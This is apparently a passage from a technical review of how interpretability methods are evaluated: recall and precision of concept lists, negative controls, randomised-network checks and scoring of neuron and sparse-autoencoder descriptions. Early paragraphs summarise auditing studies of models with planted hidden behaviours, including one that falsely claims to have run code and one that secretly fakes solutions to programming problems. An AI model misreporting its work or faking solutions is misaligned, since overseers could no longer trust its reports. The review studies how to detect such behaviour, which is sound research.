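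*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests methods on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A method has to name the word from the model's activations, and because it must settle on one answer, it has less room to raise its score by adding guesses. An activation oracle scored 80 percent, an agent that looks up similar activations in a database scored 73 percent, and a sparse autoencoder scored 51 percent. Near misses such as "music" for "song" counted as correct. Every model had a secret word, so the test can't show what a method would report for a model without one.

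*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by briefly training a model on blatant examples of it while updating only a small share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. The paper compares the result with models that lack the behaviour and with behaviours the same model isn't known to have, so a method that flagged everything would fail. For one Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, training 5 percent of the parameters produced 64 percent of the effect of training all of them. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

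However, the auditor has to name the behaviour first, so this again tests a suspicion the auditor already has. For their tests on *AuditBench*, Kane and colleagues also screened the models beforehand and used seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour. This was sensible, since there is nothing to find in a model that never learned its behaviour, but it means the results apply to the clearer cases.

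### When recall is enough

Recall alone is a good enough score when someone can check every candidate with little effort before anyone relies on it. Kramár and colleagues can do this by patching each candidate component of a language model exactly. The right $k$ is the number of candidates the evaluator has the resources to check.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that hypotheses about a model's hidden behaviour were often easy to verify, but the right one was hard to think of. In one case, the model secretly faked solutions to programming problems. A tool showed the agent features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A tool that suggested the right idea, even among nine bad ones, would have been useful. Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent also helps with checking, because it returns a direction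 in activation space for each concept it reports, and other people can test that direction on new text.

For the ImageNet words, whether a longer list is worth using depends on how long each check takes. Going from U-ACE's top 10 to its top 50 finds the known feature in 11 more classes, but adds 1,600 words to check across the 40 classes. If a computer can check each word in a second, the extra checks take under half an hour. If someone has to find and edit suitable photographs, at ten minutes a word, they take about 270 hours, and most people would believe the list without checking it.

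The check also has to be independent of whatever produced the candidate. If an "honesty-steered" model makes a false confession, asking it to confirm that confession would probably produce the same false confession again.

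## Precision: counting false reports

Recall ignores the false reports in a method's list, and precision counts them. With $R$ and $L_k$ again standing for the concepts that truly matter and the first $k$ that a method reports,

$$\mathrm{precision@}k = \frac{|R\cap L_k|}{k}$$

Precision at 5 is 2/5 in the example from the last section, where snow, dog and tree matter and the method lists sled, snow, fur, tree and lamp.

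Each score is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Suppose five concepts matter. One method reports 50 concepts, including all five, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1. Another reports five and gets four right, so both of its scores are 0.8. The usual way to combine precision $P$ and recall $r$ is their harmonic mean, called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2Pr}{P+r}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of a method's two scores, so the first method gets 0.18 and the second 0.8. An ordinary average would give the first method 0.55, and would give at least 0.5 to any method that reported every concept it could.

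Precision also depends on how many concepts matter. If only five matter, no list of ten can have a precision above 0.5. A random list of any length has an expected precision of $|R|/n$, which is less than 0.01 when five of 730 concepts matter.

### Concepts nobody has judged

Measuring precision requires knowing whether each concept in the list is correct, and most answer keys don't cover every concept. In the ImageNet test of Piratla and colleagues, the key for "volleyball" lists sand, player, players, setter, scoreboard and net. All three methods also reported "ball", which the key omits because it covers only spurious features, and a ball is the object itself. Counting every word outside the key as false would penalise the methods for what is probably their best answer.

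Keeping unjudged concepts separate is safer. Suppose a method reports ten concepts, and people confirm three, reject four and leave three unjudged. Its precision is between 3/10, if all the unjudged concepts are false, and 6/10, if they are all true. Dropping the unjudged concepts gives 3/7, or 0.43, but this assumes that they are true as often as the judged ones, which is doubtful if people judged the easy cases first.

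Bounds like these can be too wide to rank two methods. If a second method's precision is between 0.5 and 0.7, either method could be more precise. But if two of the first method's three unjudged concepts turn out to be false, its upper bound falls to 0.4, which is below the second method's lower bound, so the second method is more precise.

For long lists, judging a random sample is enough to estimate precision. The top 50 words for 40 classes come to 2,000 reports per method. If an evaluator checks 100 of them at random and 60 are right, precision is probably between 0.50 and 0.69. At ten minutes a word, checking the sample takes about 17 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000.

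### Marking mistakes by eye

Piratla and colleagues used a quicker check, printing each method's top two concepts for a few classes, along with any mistakes they noticed in its top ten. They call these mistakes nonsensical, meaning "items that are very unlikely to be relevant".

This measures plausibility. A reader who went through a list for the wolf classifier from the first section would probably cross out "snow", the one concept the classifier was using. O-CBM's "clay" was among the words marked as mistakes for "volleyball", but the answer key for that class accepts "sand", and a network that responds to bare, sandy-coloured ground might well score both words highly. "Clay" may still be wrong, but a reader can't tell from the word alone.

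Mistakes are also easy to mark unevenly. For "tree farm", the summary shows "sweater" as a mistake by O-CBM and "elevator" as one by Y-CBM, with none for U-ACE. In the full lists in the appendix, U-ACE's top ten includes "covered bridge" and "gravestone", and Y-CBM's includes both of those as well as "elevator" and "baptismal font". By eye, U-ACE has two odd concepts and Y-CBM four, so U-ACE is still ahead, but by less than the summary suggests.

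Editing the pictures is a better check. If adding gravestones to photographs of tree farms raises the network's score for "tree farm", the report was true, even if it looks odd. If many such edits don't change the score, that is some evidence that the report is false. When people have to judge by eye, they should at least not know which method produced each list.

### Tests where the right answer is "nothing here"

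A negative control lets the evaluator count false reports without judging each concept. The evaluator sets up a case where there is known to be nothing to find, so anything the method reports is false.

Piratla and colleagues ran two tests in which they added irrelevant concepts to the list. The first used the networks trained to tell cars from planes, whose list had twelve concepts, such as "headlights", "wings" and the planted letters. They gradually added the names of up to 50 animals and tracked the average rank of the original twelve. That average is 6.5 if the twelve stay at the top, and a random order of all 62 concepts gives 31.5. U-ACE kept the original concepts near the top, but O-CBM and Y-CBM got worse as the list grew. The second test added the names of fruits to a list of four colours, for a small network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. U-ACE was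 again much less affected.

These controls depend on the added concepts being irrelevant, and some may not be. The animals include "jaguar", which CLIP may well associate with cars. The fruits include "tomato" and "lime". CLIP probably gives a plain red image a higher score for "tomato" than a plain blue one, so the "tomato" score could be a decent stand-in for "red". A method that reported "tomato" would then be using a poor name for something the network does use, which is a different fault from reporting noise. Meaningless words, or real concept names with their scores shuffled among the images, would make cleaner controls.

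### Why more candidates can mean more false reports

Piratla and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a standard linear estimator should fail as concepts are added. Suppose the network's output is $w\cdot x$, and each concept's true direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space as the input $x$. The first concept's direction is $w$ itself, so it determines the output completely. The other concepts' true directions are perpendicular to $w$, which makes them irrelevant, but the method has only noisy estimates of them.

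The argument approximates each concept's weight by the overlap between its estimated direction and $w$. For the first concept this is 1. For an irrelevant concept it is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the size of the noise. It stays below 1 with probability $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true concept comes first only if all $m$ irrelevant ones stay below 1, and if their errors are independent this has probability

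$$\Phi(1/\sigma)^m$$

With $\sigma = 0.49$, each irrelevant concept ranks below the true one with probability 0.98, but the probability that the true concept ranks first is 0.82 among 10 irrelevant concepts, 0.36 among 50 and 0.02 among 200. U-ACE avoids this in the idealised setting because it uses the average direction of each concept and shrinks the noisy ones, so every irrelevant concept gets a weight of 0.

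The arithmetic is right for a method that scores each concept separately, but not for an ordinary linear regression, which chooses all the weights together. Here the first concept reproduces the output exactly, so the best joint fit gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0, unless there are so many concepts that several fits are perfect. Take $w = (1, 0)$ and an irrelevant concept with true direction $(0, 1)$ and noisy estimate $(1.2, 1)$. Its overlap with $w$ is 1.2, so scoring concepts separately would rank it first. But any sum that included it would have a nonzero second coordinate, so the joint fit leaves it out. The proof goes wrong by treating the noisy directions as perpendicular to the first concept while also relying on their overlap with $w$, which is the first concept's direction.

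The experiment with animals still counts against O-CBM and Y-CBM, whatever the cause. One likely cause is that no real concept score matches the output exactly, which leaves some error that irrelevant concepts can fit by chance.

Methods that score concepts one at a time need a stricter standard of evidence as the number of concepts grows. TCAV users commonly test each concept for significance and typically discard scores with a $p$-value above 0.01. If none of 730 concepts mattered, about seven would still pass. Dividing the threshold by the number of concepts would reduce the expected number of false reports to 0.01, but some concepts with weak, real effects would be missed.

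### A list with no good answers

The second kind of control removes the good answers instead of adding bad ones. For the colour network, Piratla and colleagues offered only four concepts, each naming one colour from each class, so none of them should help tell the classes apart.

| Method | Weight on "blue or red" | Weight on "red or blue" | Weight on "blue or green" | Weight on "green or blue" |
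|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-ACE | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| O-CBM | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Y-CBM | 21.9 | −75.4 | −23.1 | −1.4 |

Y-CBM gave "red or blue" and "blue or red" large weights of opposite sign, although the phrases mean the same thing. The accompanying theory explains this case. Let the output be $u\cdot x$, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to $u$, and so unrelated to the output. Two concepts, $0.02u + 0.98v$ and $0.01u + 0.99v$, consist almost entirely of $v$. A linear fit can reproduce the output exactly with weights of 99 and −98, which cancel the $v$ parts and magnify the small remainder. U-ACE avoids such weights by penalizing noisy concepts, and the theory puts its two weights at about 0.01 or less.

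The huge weights are correct in the sense that the difference between the two concepts does predict the output. They are wrong only if read as measures of importance, which is how nearly everyone would read them.

The rank-based comparisons from earlier in the report would not reveal this result. Some concept always comes first in a ranking, however low its score, so "red or blue" heads U-ACE's list with a score of 0.1 just as an important concept would. A negative control therefore has to use the scores themselves, or a threshold below which the method reports nothing. The sizes of raw scores can't be compared between methods, so Y-CBM's score of −75.4 doesn't mean it is 40 times worse than O-CBM. An evaluator can instead compare each method's score on the control with its own scores on concepts that do matter.

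A method can also avoid a false report by reporting that its estimate is uncertain. When Piratla and colleagues removed all the red images from the probe dataset, most methods gave "red" the wrong importance, and a user would have concluded that green mattered more. U-ACE gave "red" such a wide margin of error that the difference between the two colours was not statistically significant.

### Pasted dogs and false alarms

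Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a control for input attribution by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene. Each kind of object appeared equally often in each kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1 percent to 9.7, about chance level, but the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0 percent to 95.5. The objects therefore matter a great deal to the object network and hardly at all to the scene network.

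This allows three tests, which Yang and Kim ran on seven or so methods:

- Does the object get more attribution in the object network than in the scene network? TCAV did best here, closely followed by GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, barely changed.
- In the scene network, does a pasted object get less attribution than the scenery it covers? Each image where it gets more is a false report. GradCAM and the plain gradient made the fewest, and a randomly chosen region would pass about half of the time.
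- If someone adds a dog-shaped patch that leaves the network's output almost unchanged, does the attribution there stay within 10 percent of what it was? For most methods, it rose much further in over 80 percent of images. GradCAM and the plain gradient were again the exceptions.

Methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, are likely to fail the third test because the patch is visible in the input. The plain gradient did well on the second and third tests but badly on the first. The tests can't replace each other. For example, a map that marks every pixel equally passes the third test perfectly because it never changes, but it fails the first because its contrast between the two networks is zero. A negative control therefore has to be paired with a test in which there is something to find, for the same reason that precision has to be measured alongside recall.

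Yang and Kim also varied how much the dog mattered. They trained one scene network on images where a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and nowhere else. Removing the dog from test images lowered its accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 percent to 78. When the training data had dogs in all ten scenes, accuracy fell only from 95 percent to 93. TCAV and GradCAM closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while the other methods changed far less.

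Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study of planted signals includes a similar measure of false alarms. An evaluator can give an X-ray with the hospital tag to two networks, one that relies on the tag and a clean one that ignores it, and compare their explanation maps. If both maps highlight the tag, the clean network's map is a false alarm, and a user can't tell from the highlight which kind of network they have.

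A given false-alarm rate lowers precision more when real problems are rarer. Suppose 10 of 100 networks rely on the tag, and a method's maps highlight it for 90 percent of those. If the maps also highlight it for 80 percent of the clean networks, there are 9 true alarms and 72 false ones, and precision is 0.11. If the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, there are 4.5 false alarms on average and precision is 0.67. Recall is 0.9 in both cases.

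### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control is to randomise a trained network's parameters, so that the features it had used no longer matter. Yang and Kim report that when Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018, some attribution methods produced visually identical maps before and after.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the table that turns each token into a vector. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and all the random versions. A language model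 then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and they scored how well the descriptions identified the text that activated those features.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed their activations with broadly similar accuracy. Only one version did clearly worse, with description scores near chance. It kept the trained weights, but Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared.

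That exception suggests the autoencoders were finding sparse structure already present in the text. A text contains only a few of the possible words at a time. If $z$ is a long list that marks which are present, the input to the network is roughly $Dz$ for some matrix $D$. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which represents the same sparse list using different directions, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks preserve such structure and may sharpen it, though they leave open which effect explains their main result.

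The statement "this feature responds to the word 'the'" can be true of a random network, so not all these features are false reports. It would be false to claim that the feature shows what the network learned, because a random network has learned nothing. The control tests this claim about learning, and a high description score doesn't support it.

Heap and colleagues did separate the two cases with a simple additional measure of how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract things. In the random versions it stayed low, with many features tied to one or a few tokens. They claim only that the average scores fail to show whether autoencoders find anything beyond what a random model contains.

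Earlier results had been more reassuring. Heap and colleagues mention one team that found clearly different scores for trained and random one-layer models, and another that found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Their own results for smaller models are consistent with the first finding, since random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low. Chess may differ from language because a useful idea such as a knight fork needn't correspond to anything rare in the input. Gerasimov and colleagues found a drop in reappearing features on a random GPT-2, which also fits a difference between trained and random models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues this work by testing whether autoencoders beat random baselines.

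### HARP: coverage, importance and repeats

Few evaluations of concept explanations measure both kinds of error. Balasubramanian and Feizi measure both in their tests of HARP, the agent that looks up similar activations in a database. They ran 200 summaries of US congressional bills and 200 short Wikipedia passages through the language model Gemma 2 9B and averaged the activations over each text. A sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and HARP each had to name five concepts from that average without seeing the text.

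A second language model then scored the lists for coverage and importance, both from 0 to 5. Coverage measures how completely the five concepts together capture what the passage is about. It acts as recall, and the judge is told to ignore irrelevant extras. Importance is scored for each concept separately and averaged over the list, which makes it a form of precision that allows partial credit. The judge also repeated both measures against concepts that people had written for each passage. Using both versions helps when the human labels are incomplete, because a judge who reads the passage can credit a theme that the annotators left out.

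Repeats get no credit. If a list contains "Fisheries" and then "Fishing", a judge flags the second and its importance score becomes zero. Suppose the five scores are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the second concept repeats the first. The average falls from 2.4 to 1.6. Without this rule, a method could score well by listing one good theme five times. Of the activation oracle's later concepts, 24 percent for the bills and 31 percent for Wikipedia repeated an earlier one. The rates for HARP and the autoencoder were below about 10 percent.

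HARP scored highest on both coverage and importance, for both sets of passages and both versions of the measures, so it can't have won by trading one for the other. The reported gains in coverage are 1.9 times over the autoencoder and 1.6 times over the activation oracle. HARP had some help on the bills, though, because Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to its database, which at first contained few. None of the added documents came from the test set. They present this as an advantage of not needing training, which is fair, but the other methods had no such adjustment.

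The weak point is that the judge reads the passage but never sees the model's activations, so it measures whether a concept describes the text. If Gemma misread a bill about fishing as one about war, a method that correctly reported "war" would score lower than one that guessed "fishing". The scoring rules also give general concepts such as "legal language" at most 1 out of 5, even when they apply, though such a concept might be one of the strongest in the activation. The autoencoder's descriptions were often this general, so its low importance score may partly reflect true reports that the judge rated uninformative.

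A language-model judge also makes errors, and an evaluator can estimate them with a negative control, in which the judge scores each list against a different passage from the same set. These scores would show how much credit a method gets for naming common themes. This matters here because HARP's instructions include sample concepts such as "Politics and Government", which would fit many bills. People could also score a random sample of the lists to see how often the judge agrees with them.

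The test also does not allow blank answers. HARP's instructions require it to return all five concepts and to keep a doubtful one rather than leave a gap. If a passage has only three clear themes, the other two concepts will probably be false reports, and no method gets credit for returning only three.

Another of Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests comes closer to a negative control. The task is to detect whether a given concept, such as references to JSON (a data format), is present in a text's activations. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately similar to those with it, such as code that handles data but doesn't mention JSON. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

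| Method | All texts without the concept | Only the similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.704 | 0.693 |

On the full set, the activation oracle is nearly as good as HARP. Its score drops much more than HARP's when only the similar texts count, which suggests that it often reacts to the topic and reports a concept that isn't there. The set has only 48 similar texts across ten concepts, and as few as two for some, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

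## Recall and precision for the description of a single unit

Researchers also use recall and precision to judge descriptions of single units, but they then count inputs instead of concepts. A description is a short text, such as "pets", and it is correct if the unit, a neuron or learned feature, is active on inputs that fit the text and inactive on the rest. To test this, the evaluator checks whether each input in a set activates the unit and whether it fits the text. Most units have graded activations, so evaluators often count only the highest few percent of values as active.

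Let $A$ be the inputs on which the unit is active and $C$ the inputs that fit the description. Then

$$\mathrm{recall} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \mathrm{precision} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}$$

Recall is the share of inputs that activate the unit which also fit the description, so a description that is too narrow has low recall. Precision is the share of inputs that fit the description which also activate the unit, so a description that is too broad has low precision.

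These definitions treat the description as a prediction of when the unit is active. Some researchers instead treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which swaps precision and recall. *SynthSAEBench*, for example, scores each autoencoder feature as a classifier for a known synthetic feature, so its "precision" is recall in the sense used here.

### A neuron for pets

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that is active only on pets. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on the first three. The table compares four descriptions of the neuron.

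| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have perfect precision. Intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, is $|A\cap C|/|A\cup C|$. It equals 1 only if the two sets are identical, so only "pet" gets a perfect score. F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so it ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

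If the fit is a matter of degree, an evaluator can use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Suppose a judge rates how well "pet" fits each image and gives 0.9 to the first dog, 0.8 to the cat, 0.6 to the monkey, 0.5 to the second dog, and less to the bear and the flamingo. The evaluator goes down this list, multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point, and adds the products. Each of the three active images raises recall by 1/3. Precision is 1 at the first dog and at the cat, but 3/4 at the second dog because the monkey ranks above it. The total is 0.92.

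### Rating the most active inputs

In the most common test with people, they look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the description fits. The result is recall, the share of active inputs that fit the description. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, the score doesn't depend on any other input. Both "animal" and "picture" would therefore get a perfect score for the pet neuron.

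The practice continues with language models as judges. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o scores each feature's interpretability by reading the texts that activate it most. The score would stay the same even if the feature were inactive on thousands of other texts that fit its description.

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that neurons in the language model BERT that looked easy to interpret from the inputs that activated them most in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another. Oikarinen and colleagues think this happened partly because only those inputs were examined.

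### Removing labels and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making a correct description worse in a known way and checking whether the score fell. They started with units whose correct concept they knew or had chosen as the best match, and with labels showing which inputs contain that concept. The procedure is:

1. Compute the measure for the unit and the correct labels.
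2. For the missing-labels test, delete each positive label with probability one half, as if the description were too narrow. For the extra-labels test, add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, as if it were too broad.
3. Compute the measure again, and count a success if the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen by more than 0.001.
4. Repeat for every unit and report the share of successes.

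They did this for eight groups of units from vision and language models. They also simulated units that match a concept perfectly and are active on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs. A measure passes if its average success rate is above 90 percent on both tests, for both real and simulated units. The table gives the rates for real units for 12 of the 18 measures.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
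|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
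| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

AUC is the probability that the description fits a random active input better than a random inactive one. The mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the description with its average on those that don't. Of the six measures not shown, four fail and two are borderline.

Adding labels can never lower recall, which is why its result is zero. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision falls about as often as it rises.

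The five passes are based on averages, and results were weaker on the final layer of a scene classifier. There, F1 and IoU detected the missing labels for only 56.8 percent of units, and AUPRC for 84.4 percent. For F1 and IoU, the cause is probably a cutoff that counted very few images as active. Suppose four images count as active, and the description fits those four and 96 others. F1 is then 8/104, or 0.077. Deleting half of the labels lowers it to about 0.074 on average, and chance differences in which labels are deleted can easily outweigh such a small drop.

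A second experiment used units with a known meaning, such as the output neuron for each class. The researchers used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate description, then checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. On this check, a perfect result is 1 and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best with an average of 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall averaged 0.67. Its result was 0.999 with 1,000 separate ImageNet classes but fell to 0.08 when the researchers added 400 broader classes, so testing recall only on separate classes would not reveal the problem.

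A good measure must pass both tests, but passing them is not sufficient. For example, when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, cosine similarity's score in the second experiment fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05, while the other measures' scores did not change. This shift makes no functional difference because the next layer can subtract it. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average first.

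Two descriptions that fit exactly the same test inputs, such as "doctor" and "male" for the translation neuron in the first section, get the same score on any measure.

### Rare concepts and unbalanced samples

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. The 10 extra inputs lower IoU from 1 to 0.5. They lower accuracy, the share of inputs on which activity and fit agree, only from 1 to 0.999, because the unit is inactive and the description doesn't fit on the other 9,980 inputs. For simulated units active on at least a tenth of the inputs, nearly every measure except recall detected the extra labels.

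AUC has the same weakness. In the example with graded ratings, the only mistake is that the monkey ranks above the second dog, so AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Adding 100 pictures of furniture, which don't activate the neuron and clearly aren't pets, raises AUC to 0.997 but leaves AUPRC at 0.92. This matters for sparse autoencoders because training makes their features activate rarely.

Judging every input takes a lot of work, so many evaluators use a small sample, half from the inputs that activate the unit most and half at random. With this top-and-random sampling, correlation fails the extra-labels test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If the sample has five top texts and five random ones, and one text in 1,000 contains "2001",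 the chance that the random half includes such a text is about 0.5 percent. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

Evaluators can still choose some inputs more often than others if they correct for it afterwards. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this with crowd workers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Judging every image would have cost about $600 for one neuron and one description. They used SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to predict the labels in advance, favoured images likely to contribute most to the correlation, and then gave less weight to images that had a higher chance of selection. This reduced the cost to $0.72, with 90 images and two workers per image.

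Another obstacle was that the workers gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, one worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimates.

They compared five description methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. The best method, which picks the one concept that best predicts a neuron's activation across its whole range, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods based on large language models scored about 0.12. The researchers suggest that these two methods use only the images that activate a neuron most, so their descriptions are too specific to cover weaker activations. The best method also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, which could have given it an advantage. It still came first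 for both classifiers when the researchers left SigLIP out of the step that combines the answers, but its lead was then only slightly more than one standard error. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in a neuron's activation, although the workers' errors probably lower the figure.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on a top-and-random sample. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and measured the precision and recall of their descriptions separately.

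To measure precision, they had another language model list words that fit the description, put each word in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active on it. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the description fit them. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, even though these were among the best-scoring descriptions. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Randomly paired neurons and descriptions got an F1 of zero, so the descriptions did carry information.

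Within this group, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All 300 scores were high, which leaves little room for a correlation, but the scores still wouldn't help someone choose among these descriptions. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, while the original score depended mainly on strong activations. Part of the low recall may therefore come from weak activations that the descriptions were not meant to cover.

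Vague wording also makes precision hard to measure. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". The description "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza, so its precision depends on which reading the evaluator chooses.

Using new sentences for precision and existing text for recall avoids a common mistake. Some evaluators generate pictures of a concept, such as dogs, and treat every picture in an ordinary dataset as dog-free. Some of those pictures contain dogs, so the labels are incomplete. These evaluators tend to use measures that missing labels hardly affect, and those measures can't detect a description that is too narrow.

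### Features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers now apply much the same procedure to sparse autoencoders. As *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) explains, one language model writes a description from texts that activate a feature, and another uses the description to predict activations on new texts. The benchmark SAEBench scores these predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls its score "average precision", but the formula it gives computes accuracy, the share of correct predictions.

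*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive texts per feature. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of active texts that the description fits and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. This differs from F1, which uses precision in place of the second share. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and its description fits every active text and 1 percent of the inactive ones. The two shares are 1 and 0.99, so the score is 0.995. But the description fits about ten inactive texts for every active one, so its precision is only 0.09. A sample of four inactive texts would contain none of these false matches 96 percent of the time.

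*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions on up to 50 active and 50 random inactive texts, plus inactive texts on which a similar feature is active. A description that is slightly too broad is more likely to fail on this last group than on random text.

*FADE* (2025) uses four measures and reports that methods relying on only one of them often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) applies the same four. Purity measures how well the description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, using average precision, which is calculated like AUPRC. Responsiveness measures whether texts that fit the description better also activate the feature more strongly. Clarity tests whether a language model can use the description to write text that activates the feature. Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the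 model's output.

The test items can also reveal the answers. In a test called fuzzing, a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests stored on the public website Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2. The active examples were 17-token excerpts, and in 91.3 percent of them the feature activated most strongly on the ninth token, so that token was usually marked. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples) of 0.979, while language models given the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule based only on the number of marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

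The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret by itself, because a rule that ignores the description can beat it. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every score and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. On ordinary excerpts cut at random places, predictions by a commercial model called Jev correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. That gap is much better evidence that the descriptions contain information about the features.

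Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. According to Chen's summary, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the source of the texts and which examples are sampled affect scores more than the type of autoencoder does.

### From activation to output

We can accurately describe what activates a unit without knowing how the unit affects the model's output. A neuron that activates on pets might make the answer "dog" more likely, make "wolf" less likely, or have no effect.

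Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. Suppose the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but we set a neuron said to represent years to the value it had when the same prompt contained 2000 instead. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They ran such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using groups of neurons that they chose by GPT-4's descriptions and scores. Swapping these neurons produced the expected answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones, except on numbers, where it did so more often.

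Neurons that the researchers chose because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. So part of the problem was that GPT-4 described the neurons' inputs inaccurately, and better descriptions might help people find neurons that matter. But even in the first layer, most of the effect came from hundreds of neurons together, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer.

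The 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* cover only what activates a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the unit's effect on the output equally important, and suggest that a complete explanation may need separate descriptions of what activates the unit and what the unit affects.

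## Whether explanations help people

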